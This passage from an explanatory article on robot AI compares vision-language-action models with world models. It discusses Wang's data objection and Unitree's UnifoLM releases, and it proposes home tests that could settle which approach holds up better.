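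### VLA models and world models

In August 2025 Wang's objection to vision-language-action models also concerned data. These models learn from recordings that match camera images and an instruction with a robot's movements, and somebody has to produce every recording. Developers trained one such model on about 20,000 hours of recordings from nine kinds of two-armed robot, and still added 130 examples of each task before testing it. World models can also learn from ordinary video, because a film of a cup tipping over shows how cups behave even without recorded motor commands. 千龙网 reports that Wang considered world models more promising.

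Video shows that a finger pushed the cup but not how hard. A world model therefore also needs some robot data to learn what the robot's commands will do. Predicting several possible futures before each movement also takes time, and a robot holding a slippery glass has little to spare.

Unitree now develops both types and has released several models under the name UnifoLM since September 2025. At the July fair, 光锥智能 found that companies argued much less about the two approaches than before and that most now mixed them. Wang's criticism looks fair in retrospect, though the wiring robot and the pharmacy show that robot-trained models can do useful work in a prepared setting. Since September, the livelier debate has been about whether robot companies should train their own large models at all.

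### Results that would favour each side

Wang would have a strong case if an outside group tested the next general model in a few dozen unfamiliar homes and it could plug in chargers, load dishwashers and unscrew bottle caps most of the time. The model would have to do this in a few minutes instead of an hour, without examples of those tasks or hints about where to grip. It could use a fast controller on the robot, provided nobody had trained the controller for those tasks. The group would also have to publish the failures.

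Wang's critics would have the better case if new models kept improving at planning while their success rates with plugs and bottle caps stayed near zero until developers added large amounts of real-robot data. The clearest evidence would come from testing one general model in the same homes before and after training it on such data. If only the second version could handle the plugs, the data would be the likely reason. OpenAI may already be able to make this comparison, if Playground is right about how GPT-6.2 Astra became so good with robots.
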